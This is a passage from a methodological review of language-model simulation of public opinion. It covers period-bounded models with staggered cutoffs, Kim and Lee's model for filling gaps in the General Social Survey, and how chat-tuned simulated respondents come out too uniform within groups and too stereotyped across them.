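The method did much worse on consumer confidence. The team compared monthly models with 22 questions that the University of Michigan asked every month in 2019 and 2020, and the overall correlation was only 0.10. It depended heavily on what the question was about:

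| Subject of the question | Looking back | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The country | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The respondent's own situation | −0.27 | 0.13 |

(The paper prints the negative figure without its minus sign, but its confidence interval lies entirely below zero.) People learn about the national economy from the news, but they know from their own lives whether they are better off than five years ago. Old newspapers probably also covered the national economy more fully than individual families' finances, so a model trained on them should do better on whether business in general was recovering in 1936 than on whether respondents' families were managing.

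The most useful result for historical work is that Chu and colleagues' models tracked a change in opinion. The team trained a series of weekly models on the *New York Times* and estimated the share of its readers who would call the coronavirus a minor threat. The estimate fell from about 45 percent in late January 2020 to about 25 percent over the next few months, in line with the surveys. Some of that accuracy presumably comes from the regression, which the team fitted to surveys from the same spring, but the models differed only in the news they were trained on.

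In more recent work, Kozlowski and Evans (2025) returned to the promise and dangers of simulated people in general in *Simulating Subjects*. Chi and colleagues kept the idea of comparing media with surveys, but used film characters in place of news audiences. In *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, Cerina and Duch (2026) sampled real social media accounts instead of inventing respondents. They chose accounts that had posted about the candidates before the 2020 presidential election, used a language model to estimate each owner's demographic details and vote, and then adjusted the results to match the population. Because the model reads what real people wrote, it only needs to classify their opinions. A historian could try the same with signed letters to a newspaper, although the results would need much more adjustment.

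### Matched models with staggered cutoffs

If Talkie estimated approval of working wives at 30 percent, nobody could tell why its figure was higher than Gallup's 18 percent. The cause might be the educated men who wrote most of its text, the six years between its cutoff and the poll, the wording of the prompt or the limits of a fairly small model. A set of models identical except for their cutoffs would separate these explanations. In 2024, Kozlowski and colleagues called for models trained on successive periods, and Yakura and colleagues propose a "century ladder" of cutoffs from 1900 to 2000.

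A test of this kind would use models with different cutoff dates but the same size, the same amount of training text and the same mix of books and newspapers. Researchers would first ask each model the questions from polls taken in the year or so after its cutoff, so that its training text would exclude the results but include nearly everything the public had read. They would then ask every model the questions from every poll. If recent text carries information about opinion, a model whose text ends in 1939 should match a 1940 poll more closely than one whose text ends in 1933. Comparing these with a model whose text ends in 1946 would show how much hindsight changes the answer.

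The main score would be

(later model's answer − earlier model's answer) / (later poll − earlier poll),

which is the magnitude ratio with two models in place of one. A bias that both models share, such as too much text by wealthy writers, cancels out of the top line. Support for having every able-bodied man serve in the armed forces doubled between 1939 and early 1941, so it would make a good test question. A model with text through 1940 has read about the fall of France and one that stops in 1939 has not. Researchers would also need questions on which opinion stayed the same, to check that the models do not drift apart for some other reason.

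Several suitable families of models exist or are in development. Luo and colleagues list small BERT-type models trained on American newspapers, with cutoffs between 1900 and 1963. daily.dev describes Ranke-4B, which researchers at the University of Zurich are training from scratch with five cutoffs. For work in finance, several groups, including He, Lv and colleagues, have built models with yearly cutoffs so that forecasts cannot draw on later news.

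| Family | Cutoffs | Largest model (parameters) | Polls after the cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper models | Between 1900 and 1963 | 110 million | Gallup, for cutoffs from 1934 |
| Ranke-4B | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939, 1946 | 4 billion | Gallup, for the last two |
| Finance models | Yearly, 2000 to 2024 | 4 billion | General Social Survey and many others |

The newspaper models are tiny by today's standards, but they cover more of the Gallup era than Ranke-4B does. Researchers could score them with the fill-in-the-gap method that Chu and colleagues used.

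A more basic difficulty is that models with nearby cutoff dates share most of their training text. If a corpus begins in 1800, six more years of print add only a small share of the total, so models with cutoffs in 1933 and 1939 may give the same answer even though public opinion changed between those years. Underwood and colleagues point out that a cutoff does not guarantee that a model learns the differences between periods within its corpus. One possible remedy, based on the weekly news models, is to finish each model's training on text from its last year or two. Kozlowski and colleagues warn that models trained in date order tend to forget what they learned earlier. Some forgetting may help here, because people polled in 1939 did not base their answers on newspapers from 1850.

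Two models' answers can also differ by chance. Researchers could measure this by training two models with the same cutoff on different random halves of the text and treating any difference between their answers as noise. They should finalize the questions and prompts before looking at the polls, much as *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* did for Baltimore, because researchers can still see poll results that the cutoff keeps out of the model's training text.

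*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compares present-day models with annual surveys of cybersecurity staff from 2017 to 2025 (excluding 2020). It includes GPT-3.5 because that model's training text ends in 2021, in the middle of the series. The aim is to see whether accuracy drops after the cutoff or the model gives much the same answers for every year. This comparison is easy to run, but commercial models differ in far more than their cutoffs, so it can't attribute a difference between two of them to their training text.

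Researchers could use election results to test models on the years before polls existed. Broadstreet reports that the Zurich team and another at the University of Mannheim want to forecast elections with historical models. Election results have no sampling error or bias from interviewers who avoid poor streets, and the records go back well before 1935. For example, researchers could use Ranke-4B's 1929 model to forecast the 1932 American election. However, an election covers only one question and only the people who were allowed to vote and did.

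The tests should probably begin with the yearly models from 2000 onwards. Surveys from those years have known margins of error and often kept the same question wording, so a failure would be easier to trace to the models. If models trained on text up to 2005 and up to 2015 cannot reproduce how opinion changed between those years, a difference between the 1933 and 1939 models would mean very little.

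## Models trained on survey records to fill in missing years

Period-bounded models learn about opinion from printed text. A model can also learn from survey answers, which record opinion more directly but have large gaps. In the General Social Survey (GSS), about 60 percent of questions appear in only one year and another 17 percent in two. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) trained a model to fill these gaps, using the answers of 68,846 people to 3,699 questions in 33 survey waves from 1972 to 2021.

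### How the model represents a question, a person and a year

The model estimates the probability that a given person would agree with a given statement in a given year. It describes each of the three with a list of 50 numbers:

- For the question, a language model called Alpaca-7B reads the wording and turns it into 4,096 numbers, which a small added layer reduces to 50.
- For the respondent, the 50 numbers start out random, and training adjusts them until they help predict that person's answers. People who answer alike end up with similar numbers.
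- For the year, the numbers also start out random, and years with similar answers end up close together.

A network joins these lists into one list of 150 numbers, x₀, and passes it through three "cross layers". Each layer computes

new x = x₀ × (Wx + b) + x,

where W and b are learned weights and the multiplication by x₀ is entry by entry. Multiplying lets the effect of one number depend on the others. In Kim and Lee's example, one number marks a question about vaccines, another a conservative respondent and a third a pandemic year, and the prediction depends on all three together. Further layers turn the result into a probability. To estimate national opinion, Kim and Lee average the probabilities using the survey's weights and then correct a bias that this averaging introduces.

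They describe the method as fine-tuning in a broad sense, but they leave Alpaca unchanged and train only the parts around it. When they updated Alpaca in a small experiment, the results barely changed. A training run costs about seven dollars.

Kim and Lee reduced every question to two answers. They counted "strongly agree" and "agree" as agreement and grouped "neither" with disagreement. The model therefore can't show whether mild support became strong.

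Alpaca receives the question but not the year. This makes one kind of leakage unlikely, because the model can't retrieve a particular year's result from its training data without the year as input. It also means that training text about the 1970s can't inform an estimate for 1975 in particular, so all of the method's information about a period comes from the survey.

### Hidden answers, hidden years and hidden questions

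To test the model, Kim and Lee hid about a tenth of the data, trained on the rest and predicted what they had hidden, then repeated this for each of the other nine tenths. They ran the test in three ways, hiding single answers, all the answers to a question in one year (the test of retrodiction), or all the answers to a question in every year.

They scored individual predictions by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen "agree" above a randomly chosen "disagree". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The last two columns show how often the estimated national percentage came close to the survey's.

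| What the model had to predict | AUC | Within 3 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing answer | 0.868 | 74.0% | 91.9% |
| A question not asked that year | 0.862 | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| A question never asked | 0.701 | 10.8% | 17.5% |

(The paper also gives 0.829 for retrodiction. That figure probably includes questions the survey asked in only one year, which become questions never asked once that year is hidden. The breakdown behind 0.862 covers about 12 million answers, while the whole test hid about 14 million.)

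Retrodiction does so well partly because the model has real respondents' answers to other questions. If a question from 1985 is hidden, for example, the model only has to predict how that year's respondents would have answered one more question, which is far easier than simulating the 1985 public from the date alone.

For national percentages, the correlation between estimates and survey results was above 0.98, but this is weak evidence that the estimates track change over time. If agreement on three questions rose from 10 to 15 percent, from 50 to 55 and from 90 to 95, a model that answered 10, 50 and 90 in both years would miss every change. Its correlation across both years would still be 0.997, because agreement varies much more between questions than between years. The share of estimates within three points is more useful, although a magnitude ratio would be better still.

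Most of the hidden years were also relatively easy to fill in. In 68 percent of the cases behind the retrodiction results, the survey had asked the question both before and after the hidden year, and the average error was 3.4 points. The error was 4.6 points when the hidden year came before all the other years in which the question was asked, and 4.9 when it came after them. Accuracy fell only slightly with distance in time, but the most distant category, "eight years or more", groups a gap of eight years with one of thirty.

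### Trend lines and matrix methods

Kim and Lee compared their model with a simpler way to fill in a missing year, fitting a logistic curve to the question's other years. A logistic curve can't go below 0 or above 100 percent. They also tried matrix factorisation, a method common in recommendation systems. It arranges the answers in a grid of people and questions and fills the blanks from patterns in the other answers, without using the wording of the questions.

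| Hidden cases | Kim and Lee's model | Trend line | Matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.8 | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| Opinion volatile | 4.5 | 4.2 | 10.9 |
| Nearest other year at least 3 years away | 4.7 | 5.0 | 16.9 |
| Two other years available | 4.7 | 5.5 | 18.3 |
| One other year available | 5.1 | – | 21.5 |

The figures are average errors in percentage points. Overall, the trend line was closer to the survey than the language-model method was. Part of that lead may come from leaving out questions with data from only one other year, which are harder and can't be fitted with a line. Kim and Lee's model did better when the data were sparse or distant, but by less than a point. They say that it also beat every alternative on volatile opinions. It did have the highest correlation there (0.960 against 0.959), but the trend line had a smaller error.

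The method could be most useful for the questions in the last row, which have data from one other year. A researcher could instead carry that year's result over, but the row doesn't include this baseline for comparison. The method's error of 5.1 points might be much better than the baseline's or no better at all.

The new model's advantage over older methods was clearer for individual answers. In retrodiction, matrix factorisation reached an AUC of 0.807, and multiple imputation, the usual way to fill in missing survey answers, reached 0.727. But for single missing answers, matrix factorisation almost matched the new model (0.856 against 0.868). Kim and Lee consider the older methods adequate when only scattered answers are missing.

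### Polls by other organisations

GSS data can't show whether an estimate is right for a year when the survey didn't include the question. For a later version of the paper, Kim and Lee therefore searched the Roper Center's archive for polls with equivalent questions. They shortlisted pairs of questions with similar wording and used Gemini to identify the pairs that really matched.

Kim and Lee found 624 cases in which another organisation had asked a question in a year when the GSS hadn't. The model's estimates missed these polls by 12.0 points on average. When the GSS and another organisation had asked matching questions in the same year, their results differed by 11.2 points. Kim and Lee treat this difference as the smallest error that any model trained on the GSS could achieve, and conclude that theirs comes close.

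A gap of 11 points between two surveys of the same public is much too large to be sampling error, so many of the matched questions were probably not equivalent. Gemini was asked whether agreeing with one question "would generally imply" agreeing with the other. Someone who wants abortion to be legal in all cases presumably also wants it legal after rape, but the two questions get very different percentages. With matches this loose, the check can rule out large errors but can't show that a retrodicted figure is accurate to within a few points.

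### The people the model predicts worst

In retrodiction, the AUC was 0.823 for people who hadn't finished high school and 0.850 for those with graduate degrees. It was 0.821 in the lowest income group and 0.845 in the highest. For Black respondents it was 0.819, compared with 0.836 for white respondents. The model also predicted independents less accurately than strong partisans.

Replacing Alpaca with a model trained on more representative text would probably not close these gaps. Many of the people missing from the printed record belong to these groups, but matrix factorisation, which uses no text, had much the same gaps. Kim and Lee suggest that the opinions of educated and partisan people are more closely related to one another, so knowing a few of them helps more in predicting the rest. Small samples may also contribute, since only about 14 percent of each year's respondents were Black.

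### Same-sex marriage before the survey asked about it

Kim and Lee's main example is the statement that "homosexual couples have the right to marry one another." They report that the GSS included it in seven waves from 2006 to 2018, and they use the model to estimate agreement back to 1972.

The training data has no answers to this question from, say, 1975, but it does include the 1975 respondents' answers to other questions. From the later waves, the model learns how opinions on marriage are related to opinions on sex between adults of the same sex, premarital sex, abortion and religion. It then applies those relationships to the 1975 respondents. In the resulting curve, support starts low and rises gradually.

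Kim and Lee report that the curve closely follows polls by other organisations, which asked similar questions in 16 different years between 1992 and 2015. They have no outside polls from before 1992, so the estimate for the first twenty years depends on the assumption that opinions were related to each other then as they were after 2006. That assumption may well be wrong. In 1975, someone could easily have thought that homosexuality was nobody else's business and still found the idea of two men marrying absurd. The model would then overestimate support, and no later survey could reveal the mistake. The model also has to classify everyone as agreeing or disagreeing, although many people in 1975 had probably never considered the question.

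The GSS may have asked about same-sex marriage before 2006. Kim and Lee's paper gives the year the question was first asked as 2008 in one place and 2006 in another. The GSS has used an almost identical statement, that homosexual couples "should have the right to marry one another". The paper's references include a 2012 article by Dawn Michelle Baunach on changing attitudes to same-sex marriage "from 1988 Through 2010", which suggests that some survey, quite possibly the GSS, asked a version of the question in 1988.

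The model trained on the "should" version of the question, and Alpaca's numbers for the two wordings are nearly the same (a similarity of 0.990, where 1 is identical). If there are answers to the "should" version from 1988, the model had a close substitute for the missing data in the middle of the period it was supposed to reconstruct. Accuracy hardly fell when Kim and Lee removed the 50 questions most strongly correlated with the one being reconstructed, but the "should" version wasn't among them. They say that the survey never asked both versions in the same wave, so there is no correlation between them to calculate.

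The question's wording also limits the curve's precision. When Kim and Lee had the model answer both versions of the question for every respondent, average agreement was 37.4 percent without "should" and 27.9 percent with it. They call the second figure slightly lower, but a gap of more than 9 points could represent years of change in opinion.

School busing is a better test because the model's estimate can be checked against a poll taken 23 years after its last data on the question. In 17 waves from 1972 to 1996, the GSS asked whether people favoured busing Black and white children between school districts, then dropped the question. Gallup asked a closely matched question in 2019, and the model's estimate for that year was close to Gallup's result, though this is only one poll.

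### Newer attempts

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can predict a person's answers to new questions without any training on survey records. The models received each person's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, then predicted their answers to 14 others. Despite the paper's title, all the questions came from one survey, taken after Taiwan's 2024 election. The best model was right 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 46.6 percent for always choosing the most common answer and 58.3 percent for a random forest trained on about 960 other respondents.

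Even the 52.1 percent is a high estimate for questions no survey has asked, because the prompt included the public's overall answers to each question. The models did worst on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, the central division in its politics, averaging 23 percent compared with the random forest's 56 percent.

Kim and Lee made a similar comparison on answers from 2018. GPT-4o, given a person's demographic details and ten other answers, was right 70.3 percent of the time. Their own model was right 72.3 percent of the time in retrodiction and 67.2 percent on questions never asked. GPT-4o again had an advantage, because the ten answers were those most strongly correlated with the target question, and choosing them requires data on that question.

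The other two studies test predictions of later years. In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) divided World Values Survey respondents into 28 Chinese and 23 American groups by sex, age, education and income. They trained models on how each group's most common answer changed between the fifth and sixth waves, then had the models predict the seventh wave (2018 in China, 2017 in the United States) from the sixth. The best models scored 71 percent for China and 78 percent for the United States on questions they had trained on. Adding descriptions of three relevant news events raised the best scores to 82 and 80 percent. Models given only a description of the group mostly scored between 45 and 65 percent.

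Most of that improvement could come from copying the group's previous answer, which was in the prompt. In the *ChronoCulture* benchmark, the most common answer usually stayed the same even when opinion shifted. Pi and colleagues do not compare their models with a baseline that repeats the sixth-wave answers, so readers cannot tell how much change the models predicted.

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, asked whether larger models will solve these problems without special training. One of their tasks used a panel study that had interviewed the same Americans six times since 1986. Models saw a person's earlier answers and predicted that person's 2019 answers. The best of 35 open models was right 65 percent of the time. Ziems and colleagues estimate that gaining five more percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computing,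 and that accuracy would level off at about 77 percent.

They expect much faster progress in simulating opinion at a single date, at least for countries that appear often in English web text. General ability on standard benchmarks accounted for 60 percent of the differences between models in simulating Canadians, but only 6 percent in simulating Pakistanis. These forecasts are extrapolated from fairly small models trained only to predict text, so the exact figures deserve little trust. A more believable conclusion is that extra text helps a model describe opinion more than it helps the model predict how a particular person's answers change over the years.

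### What the language model contributes

A sceptic could say that Kim and Lee's method interpolates between survey answers from neighbouring years and related questions, and would work about as well without a model trained on text. Their comparison of language models supports much of this. The table gives the method's AUC for each language model used to process the questions.

| Model that reads the questions | Missing answer | Question not asked that year | Question never asked |
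|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 0.868 | 0.862 | 0.701 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.866 | 0.861 | 0.661 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.860 | 0.854 | 0.573 |
| None (matrix factorisation) | 0.856 | 0.807 | – |

RoBERTa-large is much smaller and older than Alpaca, yet it scored only 0.008 lower in retrodiction. If knowledge from text contributed much to retrodiction, a model with so much less of it should have fallen further behind. Matrix factorisation did worse than all three, but it also lacks the year and the cross layers, and either could explain the difference. When Kim and Lee added the questions' text to matrix factorisation, its retrodiction became slightly worse.

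They also shuffled the question numbers in the trained model, which reduced the AUC from 0.857 to 0.509, close to chance. This shows that the model's predictions depend on identifying the question, but a fixed list of random numbers for each question could do that without a language model. Shuffling the years reduced the AUC only to 0.849. The GSS interviews new people in each wave, so a respondent's own numbers already reflect that year's opinions, and the small drop doesn't show that time hardly matters.

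Language models do help with questions that were never asked. The wording is then the only link between the new question and the old ones, and better language models did much better. Ma and Powell, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, also found that GPT-4o could recreate the correlations between people's attitudes, so text does carry information about which opinions go together. Accuracy is still in doubt for these unasked questions, since fewer than one estimate in five came within five points of the survey. Some of the hidden questions also closely resembled visible ones, as the two versions of the marriage question show.

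The most direct way to test whether the language model improves retrodiction is to train the same network twice, once with Alpaca's embeddings of the questions and once with question embeddings that start out random, as the respondents' do. If both versions retrodict equally well, the text adds nothing. The best questions for this comparison are those asked in only one other year, with that year's result as the baseline. To test predictions for questions that were never asked, researchers should remove nearly identical questions from the training data and compare the model's predictions with the result of the most similar question left.

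None of this would show that text contains information about past opinion, because Alpaca is never given the year. To test that, researchers could replace the learned numbers for each year with numbers computed from that year's newspapers. The corrected Gallup files from 1936 to 1945 would suit this test, although each poll has far fewer questions than the GSS. Researchers could hide every answer from 1941 except those that describe the respondents, then predict the hidden answers twice, once with year numbers computed from 1941 newspapers and once with the average of the numbers learned from the 1940 and 1942 polls. If the predictions using newspapers were more accurate, the text would have supplied information that the neighbouring polls could not.

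## Simulated respondents who are too alike or too stereotyped

Kim and Lee's method can distinguish one respondent from another because it has each person's answers to many other questions. A prompted model usually has only a short description of the person, and filling in the rest tends to produce two errors. The first is homogeneity, or too little variation among respondents. Homogeneity within a social group is called flattening, as when simulated Baptists are more alike than real ones. The second error is exaggerating the differences between groups. A simulation can make both errors and still get the overall result right.

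### A correct total made up of the wrong people

Suppose that a population consists of two groups of equal size, and that 60 percent of one and 40 percent of the other support a policy. Count each supporter as 1 and everyone else as 0. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, then has two parts:

total variance = variance between the groups + average variance within them.

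When a share p of people support something, the total variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half support it. If support is 60 percent in one group and 40 percent in another of equal size, each group's average is 0.10 from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 0.10², or 0.01. A simulation that puts support at 90 and 10 percent has the same total variance, but the variance between the groups rises to 0.40², or 0.16.

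| | Support in each group | Total | Variance between groups | Variance within groups | Share between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 60% and 40% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Simulation | 90% and 10% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 64% |

On a yes-or-no question, the overall percentage answering yes determines the total variance. If a simulation gets that percentage right but makes the members of each group too alike, it must also make the groups too different from each other. On longer scales, the average doesn't determine the variance. If every simulated respondent rates a politician at 50 out of 100, the average may be right even though the simulated ratings don't vary at all.

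### ChatGPT's partisans in 2023

In 2023, five political scientists compared ChatGPT 3.5 with the American National Election Studies (ANES). They gave the model descriptions of 7,530 participants from 2016 and 2020, including age, race, income, party and ideology, and stated the year. They then asked it to rate social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), as each person would.

All the average ratings were within one standard deviation of the survey's. That is a loose test, because individual people's ratings differ so much that an average can be many points off and still pass. The simulated ratings also varied less than the real ones, especially for racial and religious groups. When the team separated the respondents by party, many averages were off by 10 to 20 points. Simulated Democrats, for example, rated liberals too high and conservatives too low.

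A researcher who used these answers to plan a survey would have interviewed far too few people. The simulated data implied that 33 partisans would be enough to detect whether hostility between the parties had grown since 2012. The same calculation with the ANES figures gives about 300, because real partisans had changed less on average and differed more from each other.

The team also ran regressions, whose coefficients estimate how much a rating changes with one characteristic when the others stay the same. In 48 percent of cases the simulated coefficient differed significantly from the real one, and about a third of those had the wrong sign. The coefficients for ideology were the most accurate. The associations with party were in the right direction but tended to be too strong.

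Prompts that gave only a person's politics worked about as well as the full description, while prompts that left politics out did much worse on politically charged groups. After OpenAI updated the model in June 2023, the same prompt produced milder answers, with the coldest ratings rising and the warmest falling. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, so the size of these errors doesn't apply to current models, but a company can still change a commercial model between a researcher's first run and the replication.

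### When party stands in for the person

Models from late 2026 make the same kind of error. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* gave three of them the demographic details, party and ideology of American survey respondents. One of its surveys had 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. Each number in the table is the simulated figure divided by the human one, so 1 would be a perfect match.

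| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation within parties | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |

Comparing two samples of real people gave ratios between 0.98 and 1.20. Since the 1960s, political scientists have found that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and that consistent ideologies are concentrated among people who follow politics closely. The simulated respondents look more like party activists than the general public. GPT-6.1-Sol did worst on every measure, perhaps partly because it answered all of a person's questions in one request and could make the answers consistent.

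Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested a wider range of models on 30 policy questions from a 2021 survey of more than 17,000 Americans. The GPT-3.5 results in their draft show how errors for different groups can cancel when the groups are combined. The model's average error was 10 points for all respondents together, but 18 for Democrats, 17 for independents and 30 for Republicans. Every model they tested did worse on Republicans than on Democrats, including newer ones such as GPT-5 mini, whose median error was 19 points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats. When they used all 30 answers to place respondents on a single left–right scale, 26 of 27 models put the parties too far apart.

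Shor and colleagues also conclude that models do much worse on rare groups such as Black Republicans, but their figures for GPT-3.5 are more mixed. Its average error was slightly lower for Black Republicans (27 points) than for white Republicans (29 points). However, it apparently picked the majority side on only half of the questions for Black Republicans, compared with 83 percent for white Republicans. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so which side had the majority is uncertain on some questions.

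They also found that the order of the details in a description can change the result. GPT-3.5 answered for the same 200 people 100 times, with the details in a new random order each time. Support for one abortion restriction ranged from 21 to 41 percent. Chance may explain much of that range. If the model's answers are partly random, repeating the 200 answers without changing the order could produce a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points, compared with the 4.0 points observed.

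### Groups as outsiders describe them

Even when a simulated group's answers vary enough, they can misrepresent the group's opinions. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that people rarely state their own identity when they write online. When a text does mention that someone is blind, for example, the writer may well be sighted, so a model told to answer as a blind person may draw on what it learned from outsiders' descriptions.

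To test this, they recruited 3,200 participants and covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. They then used six measures of similarity to check which of the two sets of answers was closer to the answers from four 2023 models.

When the question was about life in American society, the simulated answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Each set of 24 comparisons scores four models in six overlapping ways, so it amounts to far fewer than 24 independent tests. On political questions, the result held for non-binary people and people with impaired vision, but mostly not for white people.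 When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border, which a real respondent would have little reason to bring up.

Nearly every model gave less varied answers than people did, for nearly every group and by nearly every measure. When the team sorted each set of 100 answers into five categories, the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three.

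Replacing an identity label with a name helped in some cases. Answers written as "Darnell Pierre" were usually closer to what Black men wrote about themselves than answers written as "a Black man". Names helped less with white men and women, and most names reveal nothing about age or disability. Wang and colleagues also found that researchers who only want varied answers don't need identity labels. Short invented descriptions of someone's pets, meals and hobbies produced the greatest variety in three of the four models.

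### Proposed causes

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the way models learn. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the text that comes next, which they say favours the most likely answer over the full range of answers. This explanation is doubtful as stated. Suppose 70 percent of people say yes and 30 percent say no. The usual training penalty is the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the answer that occurred). A model that predicts 70 and 30 percent has a penalty of 0.61, and one that predicts 95 and 5 percent has a penalty of 0.93. Learning to predict text should therefore teach a model the true split, if the text contains it. The most likely answer dominates if a researcher sets the temperature near zero, or if later training changes the probabilities.

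The problem with demographic labels is better supported. In the Lithuanian audit, facts such as age and education barely helped predict people's answers. A model that predicts well from such weak information should give every group nearly the same answers, so this problem alone would make the differences between groups too small.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models, which have learned only to predict text, with their chat versions on 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey. The models answered in free text as members of six groups, such as Protestants or Republicans, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's options. The base models understated the differences between groups, at 66 to 70 percent of their real size, while the chat versions exaggerated them, at 2.0 to 2.2 times their real size. Each pair shares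 the same original training, so this is good evidence that later training produced the exaggeration.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) found a similar effect on variety. For each of 200 questions, it collected ten answers from a base model and ten from its chat version, then grouped answers with similar wording. The base model's answers formed 9.26 groups on average, and the chat version's formed 3.58. But the questions came from a test of truthfulness, where some agreement is desirable. Different wording also need not mean a different opinion. Chat training combines training to follow instructions with preference training, in which a model learns to give answers that raters prefer, and neither comparison separates their effects.

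A single mechanism could make simulated respondents both too alike and too stereotyped. If chat training makes a model more certain of whatever it already considered most likely, the effect resembles lowering the temperature. At a temperature of 0.2, support of 60 and 40 percent in two groups of equal size becomes 88 and 12 percent. Answers within each group vary less and the gap between the groups is almost four times its real size, but total support is still 50 percent. If support is 80 and 70 percent, both figures rise to about 99 percent or more, and the real difference nearly disappears. On this account, chat models should do worst where people disagree. Consistent with this, *SimBench* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models were more accurate on questions where people largely agreed, while base models were more accurate on questions where people were divided.

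This mechanism is an inference, and Grief-Albert and colleagues also consider another. Chat training may give the model one fixed character, a helpful assistant, so that a simulated Republican is that assistant's imitation of a Republican. Their experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations. Preference training is unlikely to be the whole cause, because one model that Wang and colleagues tested had been trained on conversations with the moralising answers removed, and its answers were also flat.

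### Opinions that chat training removes

Chat training also changes which opinions a model will express. In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) prompted six open models and their chat versions to state the opinion of a speaker who liked, disliked or felt neutral about a group, such as a Republican who dislikes Democrats.

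The base models' statements matched the attitude given in the prompt nearly 80 percent of the time, about 20 percentage points more often than the chat versions' did. A third of the prompts specified dislike. About a third of the base models' statements were negative, compared with only 9 percent of the chat versions'. With the plainest prompt, about 40 percent of the chat versions' replies contained moral commentary, such as a warning against generalising about the group.

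In a second test, the models listed four words to describe each American party, as 1,322 survey participants had done. The chat versions hardly ever refused, and they were better than the base models at producing exactly four words and at matching how often participants mentioned social groups. But their words were too positive and less extreme than the participants' words. The base models came closer to the participants in how extreme their words were. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither type is better for every purpose and that researchers should test both on their own task.

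Their results are compatible with the exaggerated party gap, because a chat model can give its simulated Republicans uniform positions on policy and still describe the other party politely.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning a model on real survey answers can make its simulated respondents even more alike. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from up to 14 countries, then had them answer as other respondents from those countries. Fine-tuning made the models agree with the respondents more often, but it lowered their diversity score, which measures how much answers differ between people from different countries. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and below 11 after it, compared with 37.9 for the human respondents.

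The fine-tuned models mostly gave one answer per question. They used between 1.1 and 1.7 options on average, compared with 3.6 among real respondents. On one question about trusting people of another nationality, 54 percent of people chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models always answered "do not trust very much". Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the models choosing a safe middle option. However, "trust somewhat" would have scored higher on their measure of agreement, about 0.80 against 0.74, so the models were not simply choosing the answer that scored best.

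The diversity score counts only the answers a model gives, not the probabilities behind them, so a model could have learned that opinion was divided and still choose the most probable option every time. Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning concentrated the models' internal activity in a narrower set of units. They describe this as consistent with their explanation, but not proof of it.

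Fine-tuning did less harm in the Baltimore study, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*. Without it, GPT-4.1's answers had an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 among residents, even when the prompt included each person's earlier answers. Fine-tuning on an earlier wave of the survey improved the model's ranking of which questions would divide people most, from a correlation of 0.31 to 0.44, but the overall variance remained too low.

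### Longer backstories

Longer descriptions of the simulated respondents might reduce stereotyping. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) found that, on all four of its attitude scales, respondents simulated from a person's other survey answers were more varied than those simulated from demographics alone. Nobody has such answers for most people of the past, so researchers would have to invent the details.

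Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Anamnesis*, do this with about 35,000 life stories written by language models. They estimate each narrator's age, party and other characteristics from the story, then match the stories to real survey respondents. The table gives one small model's Wasserstein distance from three Pew surveys, using the better of two short prompts and the better of two matching methods. The last column gives the human reference, which is the error a second group of real people would have.

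| Subject of the survey | Short description | Life story | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical and food issues | 0.235 | 0.147 | 0.057 |
| Political attitudes | 0.346 | 0.218 | 0.091 |
| AI and human enhancement | 0.180 | 0.139 | 0.081 |

The life stories closed 41 to 50 percent of the gap between the short descriptions and the human reference. For the correlations between answers, they closed less than a quarter of the gap on two surveys and 61 percent on the third.

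Some of the improvement in correlations may be noise, because random answers are uncorrelated. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* tested for this by drawing each simulated person's answers twice. Real respondents switched sides on 8.1 percent of their answers within ten days. Qwen's simulated respondents switched on 15 to 18 percent between draws with backstories, instructions to be diverse or a higher temperature. These methods made each simulated person less predictable without creating lasting differences between people.

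Wang and colleagues found that when they raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.4, it began to write nonsense, though its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's.

### Giving each person stable quirks

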